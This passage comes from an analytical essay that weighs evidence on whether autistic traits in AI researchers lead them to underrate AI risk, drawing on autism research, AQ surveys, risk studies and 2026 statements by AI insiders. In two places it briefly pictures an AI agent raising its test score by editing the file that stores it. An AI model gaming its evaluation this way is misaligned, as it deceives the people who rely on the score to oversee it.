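In most of these tests, the right answers are the thoughts and feelings of non-autistic people. The autistic sociologist Damian Milton thought this hid half of the problem. In *On the ontological status of autism* (2012), he called it the "double empathy problem", meaning that when an autistic and a non-autistic person fail to understand each other, the failure belongs to both. According to his definition, quoted in *The social self*, the breakdown gets worse the more differently the two people experience the world.

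There is evidence for the neglected half of Milton's account, that non-autistic people have trouble understanding autistic people. In *Do you feel me?*, Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024) showed people from the general population videos of autistic and non-autistic people recounting emotional events. The viewers found it significantly harder to follow how strongly the autistic narrators felt, especially when the narrators were happy or sad. This fits Milton's account, but it would also happen if the autistic narrators were simply harder for anybody to read. To rule this out, researchers would need to test autistic viewers too and find that they read autistic narrators better than the other viewers did.

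Double empathy has become popular enough to attract criticism. *The double empathy problem* (2024), a critique by Livingston and colleagues, argues that researchers have defined the idea poorly, confused it with other concepts and drawn predictions that don't clearly follow from it. It advises against clinical use for now. In *In defense of the double empathy problem hypothesis* (2025), Bollen and van Grunsven reply that this warning is faulty on both ethical and scientific grounds. Part of the dispute is about what the idea should predict in an experiment, and the best-known experiment has a complicated history.

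### Passing a story along a chain

*Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (Crompton, Ropar and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment based on the children's game Telephone. A researcher read a story about a bear's surreal adventure to one person, who retold it to the next, and so on through eight people. The story had 30 details to count. The 72 adults formed nine chains: three autistic, three non-autistic, and three in which autistic and non-autistic people alternated.

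The all-autistic chains did as well as the non-autistic chains, with an average of 13.0 details per person against 12.4, while the mixed chains averaged 8.9. If autistic people were generally poor at communicating, the all-autistic chains should have done worst. The results looked like excellent evidence for Milton's view, since communication seemed to suffer only between autistic and non-autistic people.

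The details are less tidy. Crompton and colleagues wrote that the mixed chains lost information faster, but their regression gives these lines:

non-autistic chains: details ≈ 22.10 − 2.15 × position

mixed chains: details ≈ 16.06 − 1.58 × position

The mixed chains were about 5.5 details behind at the first person, but they lost fewer details at each step and were only 1.5 behind at the eighth. The first person in every mixed chain was non-autistic and had heard the story from the researcher, so much of the gap came from what three non-autistic people passed on. They may have simplified the story for an autistic listener, as Crompton and colleagues suggest, or just remembered less of it. When the researchers corrected for the poor start, the mixed chains still did worse on average. But everyone in a chain depends on the people before them, so 72 participants in nine chains provide much less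 evidence than 72 separate people would.

Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. They registered their predictions in advance, used chains of six, added a factual passage, and allowed for differences between individual chains in their analysis. They expected the mixed chains to do worst again, but this time the mixed chains did not. The data favoured a model with no difference between the types of chain by about 8 to 1 for the fictional story and by 125 to 1 for the factual passage.

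In a result nobody had predicted, the autistic chains lost details from the fictional story slightly faster than the non-autistic ones, with about three more of the 30 details lost by the sixth person. The effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042) and didn't appear with the factual passage, so it could easily be chance.

The rapport ratings also changed. In 2020, people in mixed chains reported less rapport with their partners than people in non-autistic chains. In 2025, the non-autistic chains again reported the most rapport when retelling the story, but the autistic chains reported about as little as the mixed ones. Telling participants about each other's diagnosis seemed to increase rapport a little.

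Crompton and colleagues think the more varied sample may explain the change, because differences in age, gender or ethnicity could have obscured the effect of autism. They also suggest that their younger autistic participants may have been hiding their traits to fit in. Either could be true, but the simplest explanation is that the original gap came from a few unlucky chains.

For the second premise, the more important finding is the one that held up in both studies, that autistic adults passed on information about as well as anybody else. This is still only indirect evidence about theory of mind, because retelling a story depends heavily on memory and the researchers deliberately kept social content out of the bear's adventure. The participants also had high average IQs and all communicated by speech, which limits how far the results apply to autistic people in general but makes the participants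 a fair match for engineers.

### Fewer ideas or less original ones

A person could understand people well and still have a poor imagination. Psychologists often test imagination by asking for as many ideas as possible, and they score the answers in more than one way. *Verbal and Figural Creativity in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes fluency as the number of ideas and originality as how unusual they are.

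In 1999, Jaime Craig and Baron-Cohen gave autistic children a standard creativity test. *Verbal creativity in autism* reports that the children could think of new uses for an object, but they thought of fewer than typically developing children did, and their ideas tended to be concrete rather than imaginary. This is roughly what Leslie's theory of pretend play would predict.

Later studies of originality often found the reverse. Liu and colleagues asked children to complete and name twelve unfinished drawings, and those with Asperger's syndrome (now diagnosed as autism) produced more original and more elaborate pictures than other children their age. In another study, autistic children made up fewer conventional metaphors than their peers but more novel ones, such as describing feeling successful as "taking an elevator to heaven".

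These findings are compatible, because a person can have few ideas but unusual ones. But people may score high on originality partly because they miss the obvious answer, since a child who doesn't think of the common metaphor has to use a rarer one. Most of the studies are of children, and AI researchers have already shown they can come up with new ideas in at least one field.

Originality may matter more than the number of ideas when foreseeing what an AI might do. Suppose two people are asked how the agent could maximise its test score. One lists ten ways a student could cheat in an exam, and the other lists two possibilities, one of which is editing the file that holds the score. The second list is more useful, though the first shows more fluency. Fluency would matter more to a team that has to check every way a system could fail, but a team can also combine its members' lists. On this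 evidence, it would be a mistake to keep autistic people off such a team on the grounds that they lack imagination.

### Dolls, cartoons and robots

Autistic people seem to be more inclined than others to see minds in objects. If they had a general difficulty in seeing minds, we would expect them to be less inclined. White and Remington found that 56% of the autistic adults they surveyed personified objects, a higher share than among non-autistic adults. In *Anthropomorphic tendencies in autism*, Clutterbuck, Shah and colleagues (2021) did two studies of adults with varying levels of autistic traits. The original questionnaire wasn't reliable enough, so they designed a better one, and they also found that people with more autistic traits anthropomorphized more. The pattern may depend on age, since *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* reports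 different results for adults and early adolescents.

Feeling that a doll in a locked box is lonely is very different from predicting what something will do. White and Remington suggested that personifying objects might result from difficulty understanding minds. *Imagining Others' Minds* therefore calls for research on whether people who anthropomorphize more also judge more accurately what other people think and feel.

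Atherton and Cross (2018), in *Seeing More Than Human*, reviewed research that comes closer to measuring accuracy. They concluded that autistic people's difficulties on theory-of-mind tests may shrink when the characters look like cartoons or animals instead of humans. If so, some of the difficulty comes from human faces and bodies, and there is less reason to expect it to carry over to machines. But cartoon animals usually have human motives, such as jealousy and a wish to be liked, so understanding them is little preparation for understanding an agent whose only goal is to maximize a number.

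According to *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot*, some studies suggest that autistic people attribute fewer human qualities to robots than non-autistic people do, as the theory-of-mind account predicts, but other researchers dispute that anthropomorphism is an extension of theory of mind.

If a tendency to personify things did carry over to AI, people who have it might be too ready to expect resentment or loneliness from a machine, but less likely to assume wrongly that it will just do as it is told. That would probably make them more worried about AI, whereas the hypothesis predicts that they would be less worried.

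### From human minds to artificial ones

Suppose an autistic engineer does misread her colleagues. She misses the irony in a remark, or can't tell from a face that somebody is bored. These difficulties wouldn't stop her from predicting what Omohundro's chess robot would do, because that doesn't require reading a face or recognizing irony.

A weakness in reading people could well be a disadvantage when working with a language model that plays a character. But the model produces text, which an autistic person can read as slowly and as often as they like, and much of the research on autistic people's difficulties involves faces, voices and live conversation.

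Some defenders of the theory-of-mind account say that autistic people who pass the tests lack the usual intuition and "hack out" the answers by language or logic. Gernsbacher and Yergeau find this implausible, and ask why people with communication difficulties would rely on language more than everyone else does. But the explanation ought to trouble defenders of the "idiot savant" hypothesis, because if it were true, those people would habitually work out what an agent will do by explicit reasoning, without assuming that it resembles them, which is how one has to think about the chess robot. If it is false, they pass because they understand other minds in the ordinary way, and the second premise doesn't apply to them.

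The online argument that autistic people get more practice with unfamiliar minds might even suggest that they are better prepared for AI than anyone else. Milton gives a reason to think they do get more practice. Reframing Autism's *Milton's 'double Empathy Problem'* quotes him as saying that a non-autistic person has "no pertinent personal requirement" to understand an autistic mind unless the two are close. Autistic people, however, have to understand the majority to get by.

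All of this practice is with humans, who get hungry, had a childhood and care what others think of them, so it may teach only a set of rules about people. Immigrants and diplomats also spend years working out how unfamiliar people think, and nobody expects them to be especially good at predicting software. Milton was writing about people, but if understanding breaks down more badly the more two minds differ, as his definition suggests, the gap between an autistic and a non-autistic engineer may be trivial compared with the gap between either of them and an AI.

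An experiment could test whether the practice helps. Researchers could describe the set-up of a real AI test to autistic and non-autistic adults with similar technical knowledge, ask them to predict what the agent did, and compare their predictions with the record. They could also give the same people Strange Stories, which asks them to explain things like white lies, and see whether those who score well also make better predictions. If they don't, a difference between the groups' Strange Stories scores would have little bearing on the hypothesis.

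## Autistic traits in technical work and the judgement of risk

However well autistic people understand other minds, the cognitive-style version of the hypothesis also requires that AI researchers have unusually many autistic traits and that those traits make people see less danger. Psychologists have studied both links, but mostly in students, television viewers and volunteers rather than AI researchers.

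### What the questionnaire measures

The usual measure of autistic traits is the AQ, which Baron-Cohen and four colleagues introduced in *The autism-spectrum quotient (AQ)* (2001). Its 50 statements, such as "I find it hard to make new friends" and "I am fascinated by numbers", cover communication, social skills, imagination, attention to detail and the ability to switch attention. People mark how far they agree with each, and any answer in the autistic direction earns one point, whether they chose "slightly" or "definitely". Agreement earns the point on half the statements and disagreement on the other half, so a person who agrees with everything won't get a high score.

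In *Measuring autistic traits in the general population*, Ruzich, Allison and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 73 articles to find out what a normal score is. The 6,934 adults without an autism diagnosis averaged about 17, and the 1,963 autistic adults averaged about 35.

Researchers often treat 32 as a high AQ score, because 80% of the autistic adults in the 2001 study reached it and only 2% of the general public did. But most people who reach it are probably not autistic. If one adult in a hundred is autistic, then in a group of 10,000, 80 of the 100 autistic people would score at least 32, and so would about 198 of the other 9,900. About 29% of these 278 high scorers would be autistic. Carrie Allison, who has worked on several AQ studies, stresses in a University of Cambridge statement that the AQ is not diagnostic.

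The total AQ score also mixes traits that matter to the hypothesis with traits that don't. Fujino, Tei and colleagues (2017) divided the scores of 24 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults into three parts in *Attitudes toward risk and ambiguity in patients with autism spectrum disorder*. The autistic adults reported far more difficulty with social skills (8.8 points against 2.7) and with communication and mindreading (4.3 against 1.1). The gap was much smaller for details and patterns (4.7 against 3.5), the part that includes fascination with numbers. An engineer can therefore gain a few points by liking numbers and noticing patterns, which has little to do with understanding other minds.

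### Scientists, engineers and everyone else

Baron-Cohen and colleagues gave the Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ) to 840 students at Cambridge University. Those studying science or mathematics scored significantly higher than those studying the humanities or social sciences, and mathematicians scored highest. Sixteen winners of the UK Mathematics Olympiad also scored significantly higher than the male humanities students. The Cambridge students as a whole did not differ from the general public, so academic ability alone doesn't seem to raise the score.

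About 6% of the students, some 50 people, scored 32 or more. The researchers interviewed eleven of them, all scientists or mathematicians, and found that seven met the diagnostic threshold of the time. Some technically gifted people are evidently autistic without having been to a clinic, though eleven interviews can't show how many.

A much larger set of scores came from viewers of the British medical programme *Embarrassing Bodies*, which ran an item on autism in April 2014 and invited them to take the AQ online. *Sex and STEM Occupation Predict Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ) Scores* (Ruzich, Allison and colleagues, 2015) analysed the answers of 450,394 people. Those who worked in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) had a mean score of 21.92 (standard deviation 8.92), compared with 18.92 (standard deviation 8.48) for those in other occupations.

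The gap is three points out of 50, or about a third of the typical standard deviation of 8.7:

(21.92 − 18.92) / 8.7 ≈ 0.34

The same conversion as for the theory-of-mind tests gives the chance that a random STEM worker outscores a random person from another occupation. The difference between two such scores averages 3.00, with a standard deviation of √(8.92² + 8.48²), or about 12.3, so the chance is:

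Φ(3.00 / 12.3) ≈ Φ(0.24) ≈ 0.60

In a random pair of one STEM worker and one non-STEM worker, the STEM worker has the higher AQ score about 60% of the time, so AQ scores are a poor way to guess people's jobs.

Ruzich and colleagues report a smaller effect size, 0.26, which would lower the 60% to 57%. They probably got it by converting another statistic with a formula that assumes the groups are equal in size. Judging by the widths of the confidence intervals, the survey had about four people in other occupations for every STEM worker, and the formula gives too low a figure when groups are that unequal.

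Part of the gap reflects the number of men in technical jobs, since men averaged 21.55 and women 18.95. A rough calculation from the survey's regression, for people of about 37 (the average age), puts women in STEM around two points above other women, and men in STEM around one point above other men. The sex difference matters if the claim is that technical talent itself goes with autistic traits, but it hardly matters if the question is whether AI researchers have more of these traits than the public, because a mostly male profession would have more of them either way. Sex, age and occupation together explained only 3.6% of the variation in scores, so the researchers' description of the traits as "strongly linked" to STEM work is hard to defend.

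The viewers were also self-selected, since the presenters had urged people to take the test if they recognised the symptoms. The sample's average score was about three points above the usual figure for people without a diagnosis. In the survey's model, even a 37-year-old man outside STEM had about a 12% chance of scoring above the cut-off, compared with 2% of the general public in the 2001 study. Self-selection would create a false gap between occupations only if it worked differently in each, for instance if programmers who suspected they were autistic were keener to take the test than nurses who suspected the same. That could have happened, but the Cambridge students, who had not answered a television appeal, show a difference in the same direction.

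There appear to be no published AQ scores for AI researchers. The nearest category in the television survey, "Computers & I.T.", would group machine-learning professors with office IT technicians. AI research draws heavily on mathematics, so AI researchers may well score somewhat above the average for STEM workers. The first premise is therefore plausible if it means only that AI researchers have somewhat more autistic traits than other people on average. The stronger claim that the typical AI researcher is autistic or nearly so is unsupported.

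### The LessWrong polls

The closest thing to AQ data on people who think about advanced AI comes from LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded and where alarm about AI has long been common. In 2010 a user called Roko asked readers to take the AQ and report their scores. The 82 people who replied had a mean score of 27, about halfway between the averages for the general public and for autistic adults. About a quarter scored 32 or more, and 5% said they had been diagnosed with Asperger's syndrome.

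Other users objected that a post about Asperger's would mostly attract people who suspected they had it. Roko then asked for replies from readers who had seen the first post but skipped the poll. If high scorers had been keener to answer the first time, these readers should have scored lower. Another 186 replied and, if anything, scored slightly higher. Of all 268 respondents, 28% scored at least 32 and 7.5% reported a diagnosis. Roko concluded that the bias was probably small.

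This doesn't follow, as one commenter explained. Readers had to open a post about Asperger's to take part in either round. The second round could show whether high scorers were more likely to fill in the poll after opening the post, but not whether they were more likely to open it. Roko thought it contrived to suppose that a bias would affect who opened the post but not who answered the poll. But opening a post takes only a moment's curiosity about oneself, while answering 50 questions also takes free time and a liking for questionnaires, so the two steps could easily select different people.

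The television survey also reached people through an item on autism, so it gives a very rough idea of the size of such a bias. Its average was about three points above normal. If LessWrong's figure were too high by the same amount, the true mean would be around 24, still above the average for STEM workers. But the bias on a forum could be much larger, since only a small fraction of readers replied.

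Even a true mean of 22, no higher than that of the STEM workers, would be a problem for the cognitive-style version. The community would still have somewhat raised autistic traits and worry far more about AI than most people do, whereas the hypothesis predicts that people with such traits will miss the danger. But the polls didn't cover AI, so the most alarmed readers may have been the ones with the fewest autistic traits. Regular readers had also met the arguments so often that they hardly needed to imagine the danger for themselves. The polls are evidence against the claim that autistic traits prevent people from seeing the risk, but such traits could still lead people to underrate it slightly on average.

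### Autistic traits and everyday dangers

If autistic traits made people underrate danger in general, the effect should appear with dangers more familiar than AI. De Groot (2020), in *Non-Clinical Autistic Traits Correlate With Social and Ethical but Not With Financial*, tested this with 240 students, who filled in the AQ and rated 30 risky activities on how risky each was and how likely they were to do it. The activities included disagreeing with an authority figure, leaving one's children alone while running an errand, and betting one's income on sport.

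The table shows how each rating correlated with the AQ. A positive number in the middle column means that students with more autistic traits saw more risk.

| Kind of activity | AQ and perceived risk | AQ and willingness to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Ethical | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| Financial | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| Recreational | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Health and safety | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| All activities | 0.03 | −0.04 |

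Autistic traits have a sizeable link with perceived risk only in social situations, where, contrary to the hypothesis, students with more of these traits saw more danger. The correlation was 0.32, and it fell only to 0.29 when De Groot left out the ten AQ statements on social skills. One would expect those statements to account for part of the link, because a person who finds conversation hard has good reason to think it risky to argue with the boss.

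Across all the activities, the correlation was 0.03. De Groot calculated that the data were about 11 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was one. With 240 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.16, so a weak link in either direction is still possible.

Students with more autistic traits were more willing to do ethically dubious things, but they did not see those things as noticeably less risky.

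De Groot also compared men and women and found a far larger difference. Women rated the risks about 0.6 standard deviations higher than men did. The men also had slightly more autistic traits, which hides part of the link between traits and perceived risk. Among students of the same sex, the correlation would be about 0.08 instead of 0.03, a little further from what the hypothesis predicts. If the make-up of the AI workforce does make it less worried than the public, the high proportion of men is a more likely reason than autistic traits, at least judging by these students and activities.

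None of the 30 activities is much like the extinction of humanity. A pandemic, a real danger on a very large scale, comes closer. Simply Psychology's *Relationship Between Autistic Traits And Fear Severity Of The COVID-19 Pandemic* summarises a 2024 study in which people with more autistic traits were more afraid of COVID-19, with difficulty in switching attention most strongly linked to fear. Fear is not the same as a judgement of probability, and people who dislike disruption had other reasons to find 2020 distressing. Even so, this result does not suggest that autistic traits make people complacent about disasters.

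One study links autistic traits to opinions about AI, though not about its dangers. Du, Wang and colleagues surveyed 111 university students who had used programs such as ChatGPT to practise a foreign language (*Personalizing AI tools for second language speaking*, 2025). The researchers expected students with more autistic traits to like the tools more, because the tools offer structured, rule-based conversation. Instead, these students tended to find them less useful (a correlation of −0.21) and to have a less favourable attitude to them (−0.25). This result doesn't fit the idea that autistic traits make people uncritical of machines, though disappointment with a language tutor is very different from fear of extinction.

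### Gambles with known and unknown odds

Other researchers have studied what autistic people choose when they could win or lose money. Economists call a gamble risky if the odds are known and ambiguous if they aren't. Nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe, so choices about ambiguous losses are the most relevant.

Fujino and colleagues offered people a choice between a sure gain of 200 yen and a draw from a bowl of red and blue chips that might pay more or nothing. People could see every chip in the risky draws, but a black shape hid some of them in the ambiguous draws. The researchers then repeated the task with losses, so people chose between a sure loss of 200 yen and a draw that might cost them more or nothing.

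Most people dislike ambiguity when they could win something, but the autistic adults disliked it less. When they could lose something, the autistic adults were less willing than the others to gamble on known odds. When the losses were ambiguous, the condition most like the AI case, the two groups did not differ significantly and both were almost neutral.

The evidence for the two differences that did appear is weak. Each had a p-value of 0.03, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. A standard correction for the four main comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125. The choices are also only indirect evidence of how people perceived the risks.

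*Autistic Adults Avoid Unpredictability in Decision-Making* (Macchia, Albantakis and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 autistic adults with 31 non-autistic adults. When the odds were visible, the two groups took about the same risks, but the autistic adults took longer to decide. Participants also did the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from four decks and learn by experience which ones lose money. Two of the decks pay well on each card but lose more in the long run. Deck A brings frequent losses of varying size, while deck B brings rare losses of $1,250.

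As the game went on, the autistic adults chose deck A less and deck B more. Macchia and colleagues think they were avoiding unpredictable losses. A defender of the hypothesis could describe this choice less favourably, since deck B gives steady rewards and an occasional disaster, as a useful but dangerous technology might. This is probably the result in the literature that best fits the hypothesis.

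The effect is small, however. According to the researchers' model, the autistic adults took only about one more card in every twenty from deck B by the end. Many non-autistic people also favour deck B in this game. The autistic group's overall results were worse in later rounds only after the researchers excluded one autistic participant, who had worked out the game and got the highest possible score. Macchia and colleagues also cite a large meta-analysis that found no difference between autistic and non-autistic people on the task.

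Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2015), in *Extending decision making competence to special populations*, found that 15 autistic students took fewer risks than other students did. Among the autistic students, those with the most difficult social lives were worst at telling a good gamble from a bad one. This result might also support the hypothesis, because it would fit a link between social understanding and the judgement of risk. But this was a small pilot study, and the gambles were about amounts of money, not about what another agent might do.

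### Claims of enhanced rationality

Some researchers argue that autistic people judge risks better than others do, because the wording of a choice affects them less. People tend to rate beef labelled "85% lean" more highly than beef labelled "15% fat", although the two mean the same. Psychologists call this a framing effect. In 2008, Benedetto De Martino and colleagues found a weaker framing effect among autistic adults who were choosing between gambles. As *Reasoning on the Autism Spectrum* recounts, they described this as an "unusual enhancement in logical consistency". *Emotional decision-making in autism spectrum disorder* (Shah, Catmur and Bird, 2016) later examined whether the weaker effect was due to autism itself or to alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising one's own emotions that many autistic people have.

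Autistic people also choose more consistently between products. People choosing between two products often change their preference when a third, irrelevant one is added. In *People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions* (2017), autistic people did this less often. People in the general population with high AQ scores, who more closely resemble the typical engineer, showed a weaker form of the same tendency.

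*An ethical advantage of autistic employees in the workplace* lists further biases that earlier studies found to be weaker in autistic people. Autistic people are less likely to continue with a project merely because they have already spent money on it, less likely to think a detailed story more probable than a vague one that includes it, and less swayed by what others think. All three could matter in AI. A researcher less ready than Krueger to defer to colleagues might have taken the arguments seriously sooner. Resistance to detailed stories could have the opposite effect, since much of the public debate consists of vivid scenarios, and someone who resists them may have a sound reason for giving a lower probability of disaster.

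Researchers disagree about whether autistic people reason better than non-autistic people. Earlier studies used the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. One team reported that autistic people got more of these questions right. More recently, *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively in their reasoning* challenged the idea. Autistic people may describe themselves as more deliberate without reasoning any better. Even good reasoning doesn't guarantee good judgement of risk, because a person can reason consistently about a danger they have imagined wrongly.

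The animal scientist Temple Grandin, who is autistic, has argued that visual thinkers can see hazards that mathematical minds miss. If she is right, the cognitive-style version is wrong to treat autism as one style of thinking. Some autistic people would be unusually good at noticing what could go wrong with a physical machine, and the specialists who missed it would often be mathematicians, autistic or not. What a visual thinker would notice about a neural network is less clear, because its faults can't be seen the way a loose bolt can. But a person who pictures each step of a test, including where the score is stored and who can write to that file, might well spot the risk of tampering before someone who thinks of the score only as a quantity in an equation.

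### Combining the two links

The cognitive-style version needs a chain of two links, one from AI research to autistic traits and one from those traits to a lower perception of risk. Even if both exist, the effect at the end of the chain is weaker than either link. When the links are straight-line relationships, the expected effect is their product. With the gap from the television survey and the correlation from De Groot's students, it is:

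0.34 × 0.03 ≈ 0.01

Based on these figures, autistic traits would make STEM workers perceive about 0.01 standard deviations *more* risk than people in other fields. A randomly chosen STEM worker would then have a 50.3% chance of perceiving more risk than a randomly chosen person from another field.

The figure rests on the assumptions that AI researchers are typical STEM workers and that the correlation among students would also hold among them. Its weakest step is the use of ratings of everyday activities in place of beliefs about AI catastrophe. It also doesn't account for any other difference between the groups, such as how many of their members are men or what they have read.

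The next table replaces the doubtful figures with ones more favourable to the hypothesis, to show how much depends on them. In the second row, AI researchers are one standard deviation above other workers, which would put their mean AQ near the 27 of the first LessWrong poll. The correlations in the last two columns are invented. They are negative because, under the hypothesis, people with more autistic traits see less risk.

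| Gap in autistic traits | Correlation 0.03 (De Groot) | Correlation −0.1 | Correlation −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 (television survey) | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| 1.00 (LessWrong poll) | 0.03 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

If people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an effect of −0.10 would lower the average estimate by two points, for example from 12% to 10%. That is much too little to explain why some researchers find the danger obvious and others find it absurd. An effect of −0.30 would lower the average by six points, which would matter, but it would require both an extreme gap in traits and a correlation in the opposite direction to the one De Groot found for social risks, and about as strong.

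The calculation is about averages, and a defender of the hypothesis might say that only a few people at the top of AI companies matter. A trait with a negligible average effect across a thousand engineers could still have a large effect on one chief executive. That is possible, but showing it would take evidence about that particular person beyond a high AQ score or a diagnosis.

### The missing study

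No one seems to have published a study of whether autistic people, or people with more autistic traits, judge the risk of an AI catastrophe differently from others. Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving the same people the AQ and a set of questions about AI, then checking whether the answers correlate.

The study would need more people than most of those described above. The number required to detect a correlation r depends on the desired certainty. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, it is approximately:

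n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r))² + 3

Here artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which is almost equal to r for small correlations. The formula gives about 780 people for a correlation of 0.1 and about 85 for 0.3. De Groot's sample of 240 students was large enough to detect a correlation of about 0.18, but could easily have missed a weaker one.

AI Impacts got usable answers from 1,580 researchers in its latest survey round, so getting 780 is feasible. The full AQ would add fifty questions and put many of them off, but shorter versions exist. The invitation shouldn't mention autism, or it would repeat the mistake of the LessWrong polls, and the questions about AI should come first. Many people would reasonably want a guarantee that their employer could never see their answers.

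A correlation between total AQ score and the estimated probability of disaster would be hard to interpret on its own. The researchers would need to analyse the social statements separately from those about numbers and patterns, because only the social ones bear on understanding other minds. They would also need to record sex, age and familiarity with the arguments, and include a theory-of-mind test and a comparison group from outside AI.

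Respondents should also describe the danger in their own words, and graders shouldn't know the respondents' AQ scores. *Autistic traits and loneliness in autism* (Caruana, White and Remington, 2021) is among the papers that link autistic traits to anthropomorphism, and if a study recorded only probabilities, researchers could mistake anthropomorphism for foresight.

A correlation of −0.1 would be the first direct support for the cognitive-style version. But autistic traits would then account for only 1% of the variation in how dangerous people think AI is, compared with about 5% for familiarity with instrumental convergence in Field's survey.

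## Incentives, careers and identity

Autistic traits and unfamiliarity with the arguments don't explain most of the disagreement about AI risk. Ordinary self-interest might explain more of it. AI researchers may be able to imagine the danger but have reasons to discount it or build the technology anyway. Likely reasons are money, standing among colleagues, a race with other companies, and attachment to science as a way of life.

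Discounting the danger lowers a person's estimate of it, while building anyway is compatible with a high estimate, so the two need separate evidence.

### People who expect danger and keep building

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the most advanced work on automating AI research. They didn't ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI.

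Seventy signatories added public comments, which appear in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026). Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. Michael Tontchev, who leads work on safety testing at Meta, compared facing a rogue superintelligence to playing chess against one, where no flash of insight will save you. David Clyde, who works at OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, said he was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon.

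Other signatories were much calmer. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought the most likely outcomes were good, and Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Some signatories are recruiters or salespeople, who don't have the technical gifts the hypothesis is about. A signature therefore shows only that someone wants the option of slowing down, and the comments are better evidence of what people can imagine.

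Jacob Coxon, a Cambridge-trained mathematician, resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right but did not resign himself. NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End* quotes Hubinger as putting the chance above 10% within the next decade and admitting that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

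Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do and what motivates them, then published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss.

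Some of these people work on safety, so their job is to imagine what could go wrong. Coxon and Clyde are stronger counterexamples, because they specialised in making models more capable and still saw the danger. They show that a person can build advanced AI while expecting it to be dangerous, though a few counterexamples don't refute a claim about what technical people tend to be like.

Coxon also wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, which partly supports the hypothesis. But he said people at Anthropic understood it well, and both companies employ mathematicians and programmers. Coxon himself did the same kind of work at each. If technical talent kept people from seeing the stakes, it should have done so at Anthropic too. The difference more likely comes from whom each company attracts and what its staff talk about.

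In June 2026, the journalist Jasmine Sun told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi about her long, off-the-record interviews with researchers at the leading AI companies. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades, almost all of them had no idea, and they expected few jobs to be left. Their motives for continuing their work included optimism about what AI would do for humanity, a belief that the technology was coming whatever they did, and a wish to secure their own future before everyone else fell into a "permanent underclass".

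A few people Sun met in the AI world were indifferent to whether humans stay in control, or even preferred that they didn't. One was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. Like Moravec, these people can picture the outcome and don't mind it. Sun doesn't think such views are common. Her question about the 17-year-old is also a poor test of the hypothesis, because losing a job to a machine is much easier to imagine than what the machine might pursue.

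### The race between companies

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among the people building AI that progress may soon have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does.

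An example with invented numbers shows how two companies could get into this position without anyone misjudging the risk. Each company values humanity's survival at 100 points and being ahead at another 20, or 10 if the two are level. If humanity dies out, both get nothing. They agree that the chance of extinction is 10% if both race, 8% if only one does, and 2% if both slow down. The table gives one company's expected score, which is the chance of survival multiplied by the points the company would get if humanity survived.

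| This company's choice | The rival races | The rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.90 × 110 = 99.0 | 0.92 × 120 = 110.4 |
| Slow down | 0.92 × 100 = 92.0 | 0.98 × 110 = 107.8 |

Racing gives the higher score in both columns, so both companies race and get 99.0. If they had slowed down together, each would have got 107.8.

People in this position would probably refuse to slow down alone but support a rule that binds everybody. Those who can't imagine the danger would probably see no point in either. The letter and many of the comments fit the first description. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic, for example, wrote that a slowdown has to be global and that there is currently no way to arrange one. But signing requires little sacrifice, and it lets people feel or look responsible while their work continues as before.

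Irving thinks companies exaggerate how much of this is a coordination problem. According to Smartmania, he said they could stop unilaterally. In the example, he would be right if being ahead were worth less, say 4 points, or 2 each for a tie. A company whose rival raced would then get 92.0 by slowing down and 91.8 by racing, and slowing down would also be better if the rival slowed. A company that says the race leaves it no choice may therefore be showing how much it wants to win.

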